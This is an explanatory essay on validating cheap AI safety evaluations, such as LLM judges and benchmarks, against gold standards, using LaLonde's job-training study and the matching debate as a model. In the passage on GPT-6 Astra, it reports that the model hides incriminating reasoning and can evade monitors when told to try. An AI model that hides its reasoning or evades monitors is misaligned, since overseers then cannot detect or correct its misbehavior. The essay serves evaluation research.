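# Testing cheap AI safety evaluations against gold-standard measurements

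## Cheap measurements, gold standards and what it means for them to agree

Developers mostly use automated tests to check AI systems for safety. Software sends a model a set of requests, and a program or a second AI model scores the replies. Expert reviewers, human attackers or a randomized trial would usually give a more trustworthy answer, but they are slow and expensive. Developers therefore use the cheap measurement as a *proxy* for the expensive one, which is called the *gold standard*. Researchers test a proxy by measuring the same thing both ways and checking whether the results agree.

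The decision to release a model can depend on a proxy measurement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company judges whether a new model could help cause mass casualties or comparable economic damage. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have a dangerous capability. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the model stays below the preset scores, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers or experiments in a biology laboratory. OpenAI describes the automated tests as measuring "proxies" and plans periodic deep dives to validate them. Still, a dangerous model with low scores could be released without the deep dive that would have exposed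 the mistake.

The framework dates from April 2025 and may not last in this form. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described a rewrite under way that August, but OpenAI was still using the framework in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first thought that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, then ran more evaluations before deciding that it had.

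### The measurements and what they cost

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's output, for instance as harmful or harmless. Judges spread with the growth of red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what it can be made to do. Paying people to read every reply became too expensive, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges against 6,442 human-verified labels. If the output is computer code, a test-based grader can replace the judge. It runs the code against automated checks, which somebody has to write only once.

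A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it is cheap because it can be reused. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has 17 benchmarks and draws its attacks from public competitions between human red-teamers, so attacks devised once can be used to test dozens of models. Automated red teaming goes further by having software invent the attacks. This can still be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, mentions more than 700,000 hours of GPU time spent searching for attacks that work on any request. But computing time is easier to buy than skilled attackers' time, and software can run overnight.

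Usage logs take the least effort to collect because they already exist. For the same release, OpenAI forecast how often the new model would break the rules in real use by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labeling the results automatically.

The gold standards cost more because they take more of people's time. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of whether AI can do freelance projects, had three evaluators each spend up to 20 minutes on every piece of work, so a single verdict could take an hour of human time. Human red teams need attackers with uncommon skills. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system, and the work takes weeks. But the trial shows what people accomplish with the system, which no score on the system's answers can show directly.

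A gold standard can be wrong. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the wording and language of a request affect a model's safety, two safety experts labeled the same 270 responses, and their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. A kappa below 1 means the experts disagreed on some responses, and at least one of them was wrong about each of those.

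The choice of gold standard can determine the result. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) examined whether AI help improves clinicians' scoring of brief awakenings in sleep recordings. AI help brought no measurable gain when the clinicians' scoring was compared with a consensus of human scorers. When it was compared with the scoring standard used to train the AI, their average F1 score, which combines the share of real events they found with the share of their finds that were real, rose from 0.42 to 0.56. The most likely explanation is that the AI moved the clinicians' scoring toward the standard it was trained on, which is an improvement only if that standard is good.

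### The quantity in question

To judge whether two measurements agree, we first need to know what each one measures. Statisticians call the exact quantity being measured, for a stated population, the *estimand*. Two measurements with different estimands can disagree even when neither contains an error.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A version of the model with some safeguards switched off scored about 61% on difficult virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score leaves out every question the model refused, so the estimand is accuracy on the questions it answered. SecureBio points out that this differs from the help a user would get from the released product. Neither is *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance that comes from having the AI system. A policymaker probably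 wants to know the uplift for a malicious beginner.

The same gap can affect a single accuracy figure. If a judge scores a sample of replies as correct or incorrect, the share it marks correct estimates how often it would mark replies correct in general. People usually take that figure to mean the replies' true accuracy by human judgment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes the two quantities, and the difference between them depends on the judge's errors.

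### Kinds of error

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checks its LLM judge against human annotators. The annotators labeled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's labels.

| | Judge marks safe | Judge marks unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans mark safe** | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| **Humans mark unsafe** | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| **Total** | 274 | 226 | 500 |

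Here "unsafe" is the positive result and the human labels count as the truth. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe responses that the judge marks unsafe (43 of 314, or 13.7%). The *false-negative rate* is the share of unsafe responses that it marks safe (3 of 186, or 1.6%). *Precision* is the share of the judge's "unsafe" marks that are correct (183 of 226, or 81%). Medical writers and some AI papers use *sensitivity* (or *recall*) for one minus the false-negative rate, and *specificity* for one minus the false-positive rate.

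*Signed error* is the proxy's average minus the gold standard's. The judge labeled 45.2% of the responses unsafe and the humans labeled 37.2% unsafe, so the signed error is +8 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so if the judge had missed 43 unsafe responses as well as flagging 43 safe ones, its signed error would have been zero despite 86 wrong labels.

Overall agreement, the figure that papers most often report, doesn't show whether a judge overstates or understates the danger. The *SARSteer* judge agreed with people on 91% of responses and overstated the danger. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), on a training method for safer models, checked a different judge on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. That judge understated the danger, with a signed error of −6 points, because 13 of its 14 mistakes were unsafe responses marked safe.

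Readers also need to check the denominators of reported error rates. *Safe in the Future* reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 misses out of all 270 responses. The false-negative rate is usually calculated over only the unsafe responses. The paper's other figures imply that there were roughly 195 of these, which makes the rate about 13%. *SARSteer* likewise divides its three misses by 500.

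More data reduces only part of this error. *Random error* comes from which responses happened to be sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Bias* is error that stays in the average however large the sample. With 500 responses, the *SARSteer* judge's 45.2% has a margin of random error of about 4 points either way. With 50,000 similar responses, that margin would fall below half a point, but the estimate would still be 8 points too high. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, warns that when a judge treats two versions of a product differently, more tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise".

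The size of the bias also depends on how common the bad behavior is. If *π* is the true share of unsafe responses, then

signed error = false-positive rate × (1 − *π*) − false-negative rate × *π*.

When *π* is tiny, false positives can account for nearly all of the measured rate. OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns would be graded as harassment. A labeler that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless turns would produce about ten flags per 100,000 turns even if there were no harassment. OpenAI cautions that its labels may have limited precision for rare behaviors.

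### Level, ranking and contrast

People use a safety score to answer different questions, and a proxy can be good for one and bad for another. A proxy gets the *level* right if a model it scores at 5% unsafe replies really gives unsafe replies 5% of the time. It gets the *ranking* right if it orders models correctly, so that the model with the best score is the safest. It gets the *contrast* right if it correctly measures the size of the difference between two models, two prompts, or a system before and after a change.

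Suppose three models truly give unsafe replies 2%, 6% and 20% of the time, and a judge with the *SARSteer* error rates scores all three.

| | True unsafe rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 15.4% |
| Model B | 6% | 18.8% |
| Model C | 20% | 30.6% |

The judge ranks all three correctly but gets every level wrong. A buyer who wants the safest of the three will choose correctly, but a regulator who allows at most 10% will reject all three, although A and B comply. The judge also understates the differences. C is actually 18 points worse than A, but the judge's results show a gap of about 15 points. The ratios are even less accurate, since C is ten times as bad as A but looks only twice as bad.

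All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model, but the rates often differ. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human labels for hateful text and found that they disagreed on 36% of samples from the model OPT, 22% from Dolly and 17% from GPT-4. Most of the OPT mismatches were harmless text that the judge called hateful, so OPT looked worse than it was. In the invented example, if the judge's false-positive rate were 20% on Model A alone, Model A's reported rate would rise to about 22% and it would drop from first place to second.

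Evidence on one question therefore doesn't settle the others. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had 28 AI systems answer patients' questions about their hospital stays and found that automated rankings closely matched human ones. This supports using automated rankings to choose among varied systems, but it is weaker support for using them to decide whether a small change to one system helped. Schultzberg explicitly separates whether a change in the score predicts a change in what users experience from both agreement on individual outputs and agreement on the order of different models.

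For contrasts, the nearest large body of evidence comes from social science, where some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons with real experiments. Simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 in one set of studies and 0.85 in the other, but the simulated effects were too large in both. In the biggest comparison, covering 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

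Developers often rely on contrasts between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra supports the claim of better alignment partly with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. Fewer flags can mean less misbehavior or more misbehavior that goes unnoticed. The same overview reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Serious misbehavior may have halved, but the flags alone can't establish that. Human labels for a sample of unflagged tasks would help.

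### What economics offers, and where the analogy is loose

Economists have checked cheap estimates against expensive ones since 1986, when Robert LaLonde compared non-randomized estimates of a job-training program's effect on earnings with the result of a randomized experiment. In a *within-study comparison*, as the method became known, researchers estimate the same quantity with a cheaper method and a gold standard to see whether the two agree. Forty years of these studies have shown how cheap methods fail, and economists have long argued about what makes the test fair. AI researchers have run many such checks but have debated them little. The checks often appear in the appendix of a paper about something else, as in *SARSteer* and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, under headings such as "human evaluation" or "judge validation", and few use the economists' term.

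The two fields check slightly different things. In LaLonde's problem, everyone's earnings are measured in the same way, but it is hard to find a fair comparison group for the trainees because people who enter a program differ from people who don't. Economists therefore compare ways of forming that group. Most AI studies compare measuring instruments. A judge and a human label the same responses, so the studies don't need a comparison group, and the likely source of error is the labels. In this respect they are more like medical studies of diagnostic tests, which is where sensitivity and specificity come from.

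The gold standards differ too. A well-run randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate for the people in it because it assigns them at random, but a panel of experts has no such guarantee. Economists also set out to estimate the difference in outcomes that a program causes, while many AI checks only test whether the labels match.

The analogy is close in some cases. A company that uses its logs to compare workers who adopted an AI tool with workers who didn't has exactly LaLonde's problem, because the workers keen to adopt it may already have been faster. A randomized trial of the tool would be the natural check.

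## LaLonde's test of non-randomized estimates and the dispute that followed

The National Supported Work Demonstration was a 1970s job program for Americans with very poor prospects of finding work: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and young high school dropouts. Trainees worked in small crews, for example at a gas station or a printing shop, and had to look for an ordinary job when their time in the program ended. At ten sites, the organization running the program randomly chose which qualified applicants to admit. The rest formed a control group and received nothing from the program.

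Social experiments like this were rare. Economists evaluating a training program usually had data on the trainees but no control group, so they took a comparison group from a national survey and adjusted statistically for the differences. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used this experiment to test whether that practice gave the right answer.

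### Replacing the control group

LaLonde analyzed men and women separately. Most of the later argument concerns the men, because the women's data were missing until Calónico and Smith rebuilt them from the raw files for *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration* (2015).

The male sample had 297 trainees and 425 controls. In 1975, before training, the two groups earned almost the same, about $3,000 a year on average (LaLonde's figures are in 1982 dollars). In 1978, after training, the trainees averaged $5,976 and the controls $5,090. The difference of $886 is the experimental estimate of the program's effect on the men's earnings, and it is the gold standard here. The estimate is unbiased but imprecise, with a standard error of $476 and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about $1,800.

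LaLonde then replaced the controls with survey respondents. One group of about 2,500 men came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same people over several years. The other, of nearly 16,000, came from the Current Population Survey (CPS), matched to Social Security earnings records. These men differed greatly from the trainees. In 1975, the PSID men earned about $19,000 on average and the CPS men about $14,000. The PSID men were 35 on average, compared with 25 for the trainees, and 87% of them were married, compared with 17% of the trainees.

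LaLonde applied the methods that economists were using at the time, first with the real controls and then with each survey group.

| Method | Randomized controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
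| Same, adjusted for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings | $897 | −$2,380 | −$1,543 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings, age, schooling and race | $802 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly affects the estimates when the controls are randomized, but with the survey groups they range from −$15,578 to $1,714. Of those 14 estimates, 11 have the wrong sign, so an official who relied on them would probably have concluded that the program made men poorer.

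LaLonde also tried smaller survey groups that looked more like the trainees, such as 305 CPS men who were out of work in 1976 and had been poor the year before. This removed the most extreme errors, but the estimates for that group still ranged from −$1,637 to $1,466. James Heckman's more elaborate method models who enters the program, then uses that model to correct for unrecorded differences. For the men, its estimates ranged from −$1,333 to $213, which was usually closer to the truth than simpler methods but still too low.

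Calónico and Smith point out that Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard published a study similar to LaLonde's, on the same program, in 1987. Fraker and Maynard concentrated on how to choose the comparison group, while LaLonde concentrated on how to analyze the data once the group was chosen.

### Why the usual checks did not help

LaLonde considered at some length the possible defense that no competent economist would have believed the estimate of −$15,578. Economists using the old methods had tests for rejecting bad models, and the estimates from models that passed might have been good.

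The main test used earnings from before the program. Training in 1976 cannot change what a man earned in 1975, so a method that makes the two groups comparable should find no gap in that year. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the trainees still earned $7,624 less than the PSID men in 1975. An economist would therefore correctly reject the estimate of −$8,067.

An economist would also have had good reasons to reject the comparisons of earnings growth. The trainees were younger, so their pay would have risen faster anyway. Their earnings had also dipped shortly before they entered the program, as is common among people who seek training, and would probably have recovered somewhat even if the program did nothing. The remaining methods adjust for 1975 earnings. With the two large survey groups, all six of their estimates are negative and further from $886 than the rejected growth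 estimates of $425 and $1,714.

The results for women were even more awkward, because an economist would have found no reason in the survey data to doubt the non-randomized estimate. LaLonde compared the trainees with 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and were not working in spring 1976. Their earlier earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', and different methods gave almost the same estimate. That estimate was around $3,000, while the experimental effect was $851.

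Calónico and Smith object to this comparison group. Random assignment of the women began in January 1976, so women who were out of work that spring were chosen partly by an outcome. This probably lowered the group's later earnings and made the program look better than it was. If so, the error came from a poor choice of group and not from the adjustment methods, but the tests on earlier earnings still failed to detect it.

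LaLonde concluded that existing evaluations of training programs "may contain large and unknown biases". That the biases are unknown matters as much as their size, because researchers can subtract a bias of known size from an estimate.

### What a comparison group has to supply

LaLonde showed that the methods failed but had no general way to tell which assumption was at fault. Economists now use a framework for this that became widespread after his study. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) explains it in a review of the four decades since.

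Each person has two *potential outcomes*. *Y*(1) is what he would earn in 1978 if he took part in the program, and *Y*(0) is what he would earn if he did not. *W* is 1 for trainees and 0 for the comparison group, and *X* stands for the recorded characteristics, such as age, schooling and past earnings. The effect of the program on the people who took part is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *W* = 1] = E[*Y*(1) | *W* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *W* = 1],

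where E[… | *W* = 1] means the average over trainees. The first term on the right is easy: the male trainees earned $5,976. Nobody can observe the second term, because it is what the trainees would have earned in a world where they never joined. The randomized controls give $5,090 for it. The PSID men, without adjustment, give $21,542.

Adjustment tries to do better. For each trainee, the analyst takes the average earnings of comparison men with the same characteristics, then averages those figures over all the trainees:

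E{ E[*Y* | *W* = 0, *X*] | *W* = 1 }.

This equals the missing term if two conditions hold. The first is *overlap*:

Pr(*W* = 1 | *X*) < 1.

This means that every kind of person among the trainees also appears in the comparison group. If some trainees are 20-year-old dropouts with no earnings for two years and the survey contains nobody like them, it has no average outcome for similar untrained people. A regression will still produce an estimate by extending a straight line from older and richer men, and LaLonde's regressions relied heavily on this.

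The second is *unconfoundedness*:

*W* ⊥ *Y*(0) | *X*.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among men with the same recorded characteristics, whether a man joined the program must be unrelated to what he would have earned without it. This is a strong assumption here. The program recruited men because they had been addicts or offenders, and the ten characteristics in the dataset that most later studies use include neither addiction nor a criminal record. A survey respondent with the same age, schooling and earnings as a trainee may well have better prospects.

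An analyst can check overlap by looking at the data. There is no direct check for unconfoundedness, since it concerns earnings that nobody observed.

Exact matches are hard to find when there are many characteristics. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that the analyst can instead match on a single number, the *propensity score*, which is the probability Pr(*W* = 1 | *X*) that a person with those characteristics is in the treated group. Comparing people with equal scores removes the bias from all the recorded characteristics at once, but not bias from unrecorded ones, so the method still requires unconfoundedness.

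### Three sources of bias

LaLonde's results influenced how the next large experiment, an evaluation of a federal program under the Job Training Partnership Act, collected its data. The evaluation included a specially collected comparison group of people who were eligible for training but did not take part. In *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998) used this group to divide selection bias into parts.

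They compared this group with the experiment's own controls, who had sought training and been refused it by lot. Neither group was trained, so any gap in their earnings was bias. If *W* = 1 now stands for the controls and *W* = 0 for the eligible nonparticipants, the bias is

*B* = E[*Y*(0) | *W* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *W* = 0] = *B*₁ + *B*₂ + *B*₃.

Lecture notes on the study by Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the size of each part in dollars of monthly earnings over the first 18 months, for 508 controls and 388 nonparticipants, all adult men.

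| Part of the bias | Where it comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| *B*₁, missing overlap | People in either group with no counterpart in the other | +$218 |
| *B*₂, different weighting | Where the groups do overlap, they contain different proportions of each kind of person | −$584 |
| *B*₃, selection on unrecorded traits | People with the same recorded characteristics still earn different amounts | +$23 |
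| *B*, total | | −$342 |

The first two parts are large, and an analyst can remove them by dropping people without counterparts and reweighting the rest. They have opposite signs, and fixing only the missing overlap would have made the total error bigger.

Adjustment removed most of the error, but the third part, at 7% of the total, was still almost as large as the effect that the evaluation was trying to measure. Among men with counterparts, the remaining bias averaged $38 a month, and the program raised earnings by $44. The $38 is a rough figure, with a standard error of $63, so this average alone can't show that any bias remained. In the version published in *Econometrica* in 1998, however, the economists reported formal tests that rejected the assumptions behind matching.

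Another drawback of dropping people is that the effect can be estimated only for the men who can be matched. Judging by the figures, only about 60% of the controls had counterparts among the nonparticipants, and the comparison group offers no information about what the other 40% would have earned.

These results came from a favorable setting, because the nonparticipants lived in the same labor markets as the controls and answered the same questionnaire. To see how much this mattered, the researchers compared controls in Jersey City and Providence with nonparticipants in Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne. The average bias after matching rose to $216 a month in absolute value, about five times the program's effect. Matching on changes in earnings instead of levels, with a further regression adjustment, reduced it to $69. This method, a form of *difference-in-differences*, cancels any gap that stays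 constant over time, such as a permanent difference in local wages. When both groups came from the same places, its bias was slightly larger than that of ordinary matching. LaLonde's national surveys offered neither the same labor markets nor the same questionnaire, which may explain much of his result.

### The dispute over matching

Dehejia and Wahba (1999) gave the most optimistic reply to LaLonde in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They argued that the survey data contained suitable comparison men, but that the old methods had lumped them together with thousands of unsuitable ones.

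Dehejia and Wahba wanted two years of earlier earnings, because with only one they couldn't distinguish a man who was always poor from one who had just lost a job. They therefore kept only the 185 trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings they could establish. Some had joined early enough for their first interview to cover 1974, and others had joined later but were known to have been unemployed. Because Dehejia and Wahba selected the men using only facts from before the program, the comparison between trainees and controls was still a fair experiment. But the effect in this smaller group was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure.

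Next they estimated propensity scores and discarded every man in the surveys whose score was lower than every trainee's. This removed 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men and more than half of the PSID men. They then compared each trainee with the man from the survey whose score was closest. The estimates were $1,582 with the CPS and $1,691 with the PSID, compared with −$8,498 and −$15,205 before any adjustment.

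This was a great improvement, though less exact than it looks. In the PSID comparison, more than half of the trainees had scores above 0.8, but only seven survey men did, so those seven were the comparison for about a hundred trainees. The $1,691 estimate came within about $100 of the benchmark partly by luck, since its standard error was $2,209 and the data were compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

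The result also depended on including the 1974 earnings. Dehejia and Wahba reported that without them, one version of their method gave estimates from −$1,023 to $482 with the PSID groups. The CPS estimates were less affected, ranging from $1,234 to $1,588.

In *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, Smith and Todd (2005) applied matching to LaLonde's full sample, to Dehejia and Wahba's subsample and to a smaller subsample of their own. They found the estimates highly sensitive to the sample and to the variables in the propensity score. On this view, Dehejia and Wahba had found a case where matching happened to work.

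Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had misused the method. They had taken score formulas designed for one sample and applied them to others, where the formulas left trainees and men from the surveys unbalanced on characteristics such as race and education. Dehejia chose a new formula for each combination of sample and survey, and also tried swapping the formulas.

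| | LaLonde's sample | Dehejia and Wahba's | Smith and Todd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 297 | 185 | 108 |
| Experimental effect | $886 | $1,794 | $2,717 |
| CPS, formula chosen for this sample | $880 | $1,589 | $2,705 |
| CPS, formulas chosen for the other samples | −$1,419 and −$473 | $1,867 and $1,283 | −$77 and $184 |
| PSID, formula chosen for this sample | $863 | $1,869 | $2,711 |
| PSID, formulas chosen for the other samples | −$37 and $247 | $1,313 and $1,991 | $417 and $1,494 |

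When each sample has its own formula, every estimate is close to the experimental result, and four are within $25 of it. The standard errors are between about $800 and $1,500, so these close matches don't show that the method is accurate to within $25. Dehejia selected the formulas by how well they balanced the characteristics, without looking at 1978 earnings, but many formulas balance them reasonably well. Dehejia's ten best-fitting formulas for LaLonde's sample gave estimates that were neither close to the benchmark nor centered on it.

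By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Matching gave stable and roughly correct answers in Dehejia and Wahba's sample and unstable ones in the other two. Smith and Todd took this as evidence against relying on matching in general. Dehejia considered the instability a useful warning that would have led a careful researcher to give up on those two samples and keep the third. This is a reasonable rule for rejecting estimates, but it supports trusting the third sample only if stable estimates are a sign that unconfoundedness holds, and LaLonde's data on 118 women had already produced an estimate that was stable and wrong.

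### Agreement between methods and the placebo test

Imbens and Xu reanalyzed Dehejia and Wahba's sample with ten methods, several of which use machine learning. They ran the methods first on the full survey groups and then on data trimmed to remove people without close counterparts.

With the full PSID group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420, excluding the raw difference in means. After trimming, they were much closer together, and the same happened with the CPS. Imbens and Xu conclude that ensuring overlap often matters more than the choice of method. This is probably the most useful practical result of the dispute, because anyone can check overlap without an experiment.

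The methods' estimates didn't always match the experimental benchmark. In the trimmed CPS data, they centered on the benchmark of $1,911. In the trimmed PSID data, the benchmark was $306 and all the estimates were negative, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. (The benchmarks differ because trimming changes which trainees remain, and therefore the effect being estimated.) In LaLonde's original male sample, most modern estimates were also negative, while the experimental effect was $886.

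Imbens and Xu then ran a *placebo test*, in which the analyst applies a method where the true answer is known. They estimated the program's effect on 1975 earnings, which had to be zero because the program hadn't begun. They adjusted for the same variables as before, except 1975 earnings and employment, and repeated the trimming. The randomized comparison gave an effect close to zero. Every method using survey data found a large negative effect, even after trimming, and even with the CPS comparison that had reproduced the benchmark well.

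The main estimate may be right even if a placebo test fails. Adjusting for 1975 earnings, as the main analysis does, may be exactly what makes trainees and survey men comparable. But some unrecorded trait, such as perseverance, may affect both who joins and what they earn, in which case the main estimate is biased too. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, but failing it removes a reason to trust the estimate. Imbens and Xu also give an example where placebo tests strongly supported unconfoundedness, a study of Massachusetts lottery players with six years of earnings data from before the win.

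Other researchers have tried to use placebos to pick the best method for a given dataset. They assign imaginary treatments to untreated people, so that the true effect is zero, and see which method's estimate is closest to zero. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2019) tested this procedure on the job-training data, where the experiment shows which methods have the least bias. The procedure did no better than picking a method at random, and often did worse. In one case its choice had on average at least 30 times the bias of the best method. One likely reason is that the simulation assigns imaginary treatments using only recorded characteristics and chance. Unconfoundedness therefore holds in the simulation whether or not it holds in reality, so the simulation cannot reveal a method's bias from unrecorded traits.

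### Why one match is weak evidence

The CPS comparison in Dehejia and Wahba's sample has become a standard test case for new statistical methods. Imbens and Xu say it appears to be an outlier because it recovers experimental results unusually well, and suggest that it may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". A method tested only on this comparison would seem more accurate than it is.

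Their results for individual trainees show that a method can match the experimental average while getting the effects for different kinds of men wrong. They estimated the effect separately for each trainee's set of characteristics. These effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS data, where more than a quarter were negative. The CPS average was still close to the experimental one because the errors for different kinds of men largely canceled. If the program had recruited a different mix of men, the same method could have produced an average far from the experimental one.

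An automated grader can match its gold standard in the same way. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly flags 10% of safe replies and misses 30% of unsafe ones. If a model gives unsafe replies 25% of the time, the judge would flag exactly 25% of its replies. If a safer model gives unsafe replies 5% of the time, the judge would flag 13%. A developer could predict this by checking the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates separately. Economists can't do the same for unrecorded traits, and have instead repeated the comparison in other settings, from class sizes in Tennessee to cash transfers in Mexico, to learn where a method's success carries over.

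## How to design a fair comparison and decide whether two results agree

When one of LaLonde's estimates differed from the experimental result, the adjustment method might have been wrong, or the survey data might have been too different from the experimental data for any method to work. In 2008 Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong proposed seven criteria for a comparison that tests only the method. They were writing about programs such as job training and schooling, but each criterion has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

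| Criterion for program evaluations | Counterpart for AI evaluations |
|---|---|
| Chance forms one comparison group and something else forms the other | The proxy and the gold standard are two separate measurements |
| Both studies estimate the same effect | Both measurements have the same estimand |
| The groups don't differ in other ways, such as place, timing or questionnaire | Both use the same items, model version and elicitation effort |
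| The analysts of each study don't know the other's result | Human labelers don't see the grader's verdicts, and nobody tunes the grader on their labels |
| The experiment is sound | The gold standard is sound |
| The nonrandomized study is a good example of its type | The grader or benchmark is a good example of its type |
| There is a defensible rule for deciding whether the results agree | The researchers state that rule before they see the results |

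Researchers can easily break the rule about estimands by accident. Suppose a trial gives some participants an AI tool, and some of the others use a similar tool anyway. *Replicating Experimental Impact Estimates With Nonexperimental Methods* explains that the usual estimate from such a trial applies only to people whose behavior the assignment changed. A nonrandomized estimate, however, covers everyone who received the treatment.

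*Elicitation effort* is the work put into getting a model to show what it can do, including the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Suppose each attack on a model has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. Human testers who try ten attacks per request will succeed on about 10% of requests, and software that tries 100 will succeed on about 63%. The software looks far better only because it makes more attempts.

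Blinding matters because analysts make many small choices and can drift toward the answer they expect. The *SARSteer* annotators labeled responses without seeing the LLM judge's labels. The judge should also be developed without using the human labels that will test it. If a researcher rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with 500 human labels, agreement on those labels is no longer a test, and the researcher needs new labels.

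How much the criterion about good examples matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Cook, Shadish and Wong wanted to know what nonrandomized methods can achieve at their best, so they gave little weight to badly designed studies. They accepted that other researchers might want to test common practice, and a regulator usually does. If a developer bases its safety claims on a mediocre judge, the regulator needs to test that judge, with the same prompt and version, even if a better one exists.

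### Testing a grader where the answer is known

A developer can run a version of the economists' placebo test by giving a grader outputs whose correct label is known in advance. Ordinary recipes are harmless, so any recipe a judge flags as dangerous is a false positive. Similarly, a code grader should reject an empty file. These tests are cheap because experts don't have to label the outputs.

Checking a judge's false-positive rate takes many outputs if the behavior of interest is rare. When a judge flags none of *n* harmless outputs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*, so zero flags on 300 outputs rules out rates above roughly 1%. A rate of one in 10,000 would be enough for false positives to outnumber real cases in a forecast like OpenAI's for harassment. To rule out rates above that, the developer would need about 30,000 harmless outputs with no flags.

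The larger problem is that outputs with known labels tend to be easy. A judge that never flags a recipe may still flag a chemistry lesson or a violent scene in a novel. There is some evidence from medicine on how reassuring such tests are. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers used American insurance records to try to reproduce the results of 32 randomized drug trials. For most of the trials, they also checked the records against well-established effects, such as certain diabetes drugs increasing the risk of a dangerous acid build-up in the blood. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, reported in 2023 that 83% of these 35 checks came out as expected.

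But the checks poorly predicted which trials the records would reproduce. Six checks failed, and in five of those cases the main result still agreed well with the trial. The studies imitating PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, and IMPACT and POET-COPD, two trials of lung drugs, passed their checks but disagreed with the trial's result on every measure the project used. The bias in one outcome need not resemble the bias in another. A developer should fix a grader that fails on known answers, but passing is weak evidence that the grader will be right on the hard cases.

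### What twelve comparisons found

Cook, Shadish and Wong reviewed 12 recent within-study comparisons, only two of them about job training. They judged that eight came reasonably close to the experimental result, two did so only under some analyses, and two failed. Earlier job-training studies had done much worse, and the reviewers tried to explain the difference by sorting the comparisons by their design.

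Three of the successes used *regression discontinuity*. In this design, everyone on one side of a cutoff score gets the program and everyone on the other side doesn't. People just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably the program's effect. In a study of a remedial writing class at a large university, the class raised scores on a written English test by 0.59 standard deviations in the experiment. The regression discontinuity estimate was 0.49 with the cutoff on one admission test and 0.32 with the cutoff on another. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families, the two methods gave the same pattern of statistical significance in over 80% of tests. In a study of a Kentucky training program for the unemployed, the estimated gain in annual earnings was about $1,350 in the experiment, while four versions of regression discontinuity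 gave averages of about $715, $845, $950 and $1,350.

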